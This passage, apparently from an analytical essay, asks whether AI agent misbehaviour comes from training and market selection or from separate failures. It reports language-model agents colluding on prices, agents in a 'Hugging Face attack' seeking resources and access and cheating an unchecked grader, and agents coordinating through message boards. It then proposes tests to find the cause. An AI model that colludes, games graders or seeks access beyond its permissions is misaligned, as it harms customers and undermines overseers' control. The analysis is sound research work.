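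Learning this took about 850,000 rounds in the main example, which is over 2,300 years if firms change prices once a day, 97 years if they change them hourly, and about 19 months if they change them every minute. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how the algorithm worked and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that the result also depends on how the algorithm learns. When the algorithm also updated its estimates for prices it hadn't charged, prices ended up much closer to competitive levels.

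The long-run prediction of collusion was therefore largely a false alarm for algorithms that start from nothing and learn in a real market. But the delay came from their learning method rather than the market. Language models already have a lot of information about pricing and bargaining, and developers can change their instructions quickly. Tian (2026) reports that language-model agents reached collusion through prompt optimisation, which repeatedly revises instructions and keeps those that score well. A company can run this procedure in simulation, so customers may face collusive prices from the first day of deployment. A regulator who relied on the learning times of the older algorithms would then be unprepared.

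### Early steps or separate failures

A defender of the limit argument can reply that these events are early steps towards the predicted outcome. On this view, the agents that attacked Hugging Face sought resources and access because training had rewarded getting results, and stronger competition will produce more of this behaviour. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

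The reply is strongest where selection would preserve a harm that it didn't create. The setup of the sepsis task nearly guaranteed that programs that missed more patients were also cheaper. A hospital that compared programs only on cost would tend to choose those built by teams, which would give developers a reason to keep using teams. Similarly, in the Hugging Face case, as METR understands it, OpenAI's grader didn't check how agents had obtained their answers, so the cheat they had found within hours would have passed. If OpenAI had used those scores as a training reward, it would have reinforced cheating.

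But an early step should be followed by more in the same direction, and there is little evidence of such a trend. The gap between teams and single agents grew with ability in the sepsis task but not in the news task. Teams did worse in the shared-resource scenarios, which could even lead customers to stop using them. And when a shared computing budget goes to waste because most agents do nothing, the failure is inaction, not a small amount of power-seeking that competition would increase.

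The right response also depends on which explanation is correct. If training or the market is rewarding the behaviour, developers need to change what they reward. If the behaviour comes from impossible tasks, weak isolation or unclear responsibility, they can fix those problems directly, and changing the rewards may do little.

Several tests could help separate them:

- **Earlier versions of the model.** OpenAI could put a version from before the May message boards through the same test in a properly sealed environment. If it coordinated just as readily, rewards for using those boards weren't necessary. METR reports that OpenAI has deactivated the model and restricted research access to it, so outsiders can't run this test.
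- **Training records.** If agents that used the message boards in May earned higher rewards than similar agents that didn't, training probably strengthened the habit. If they earned the same, it probably came from somewhere else.
- **Team selection.** Researchers could let customers choose among teams for many rounds, with a control in which the choice is random. If selection matters, missed sepsis cases should rise when customers see only the cost, and fall when they also see the missed cases.

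OpenAI's response may provide a further test. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for new models while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. If later models stop coordinating only because they no longer have a channel, the tendency remains and could resurface elsewhere. The July attack was probably not a step towards anything if later models don't use a channel that researchers deliberately leave open, and don't seem to recognise the test.
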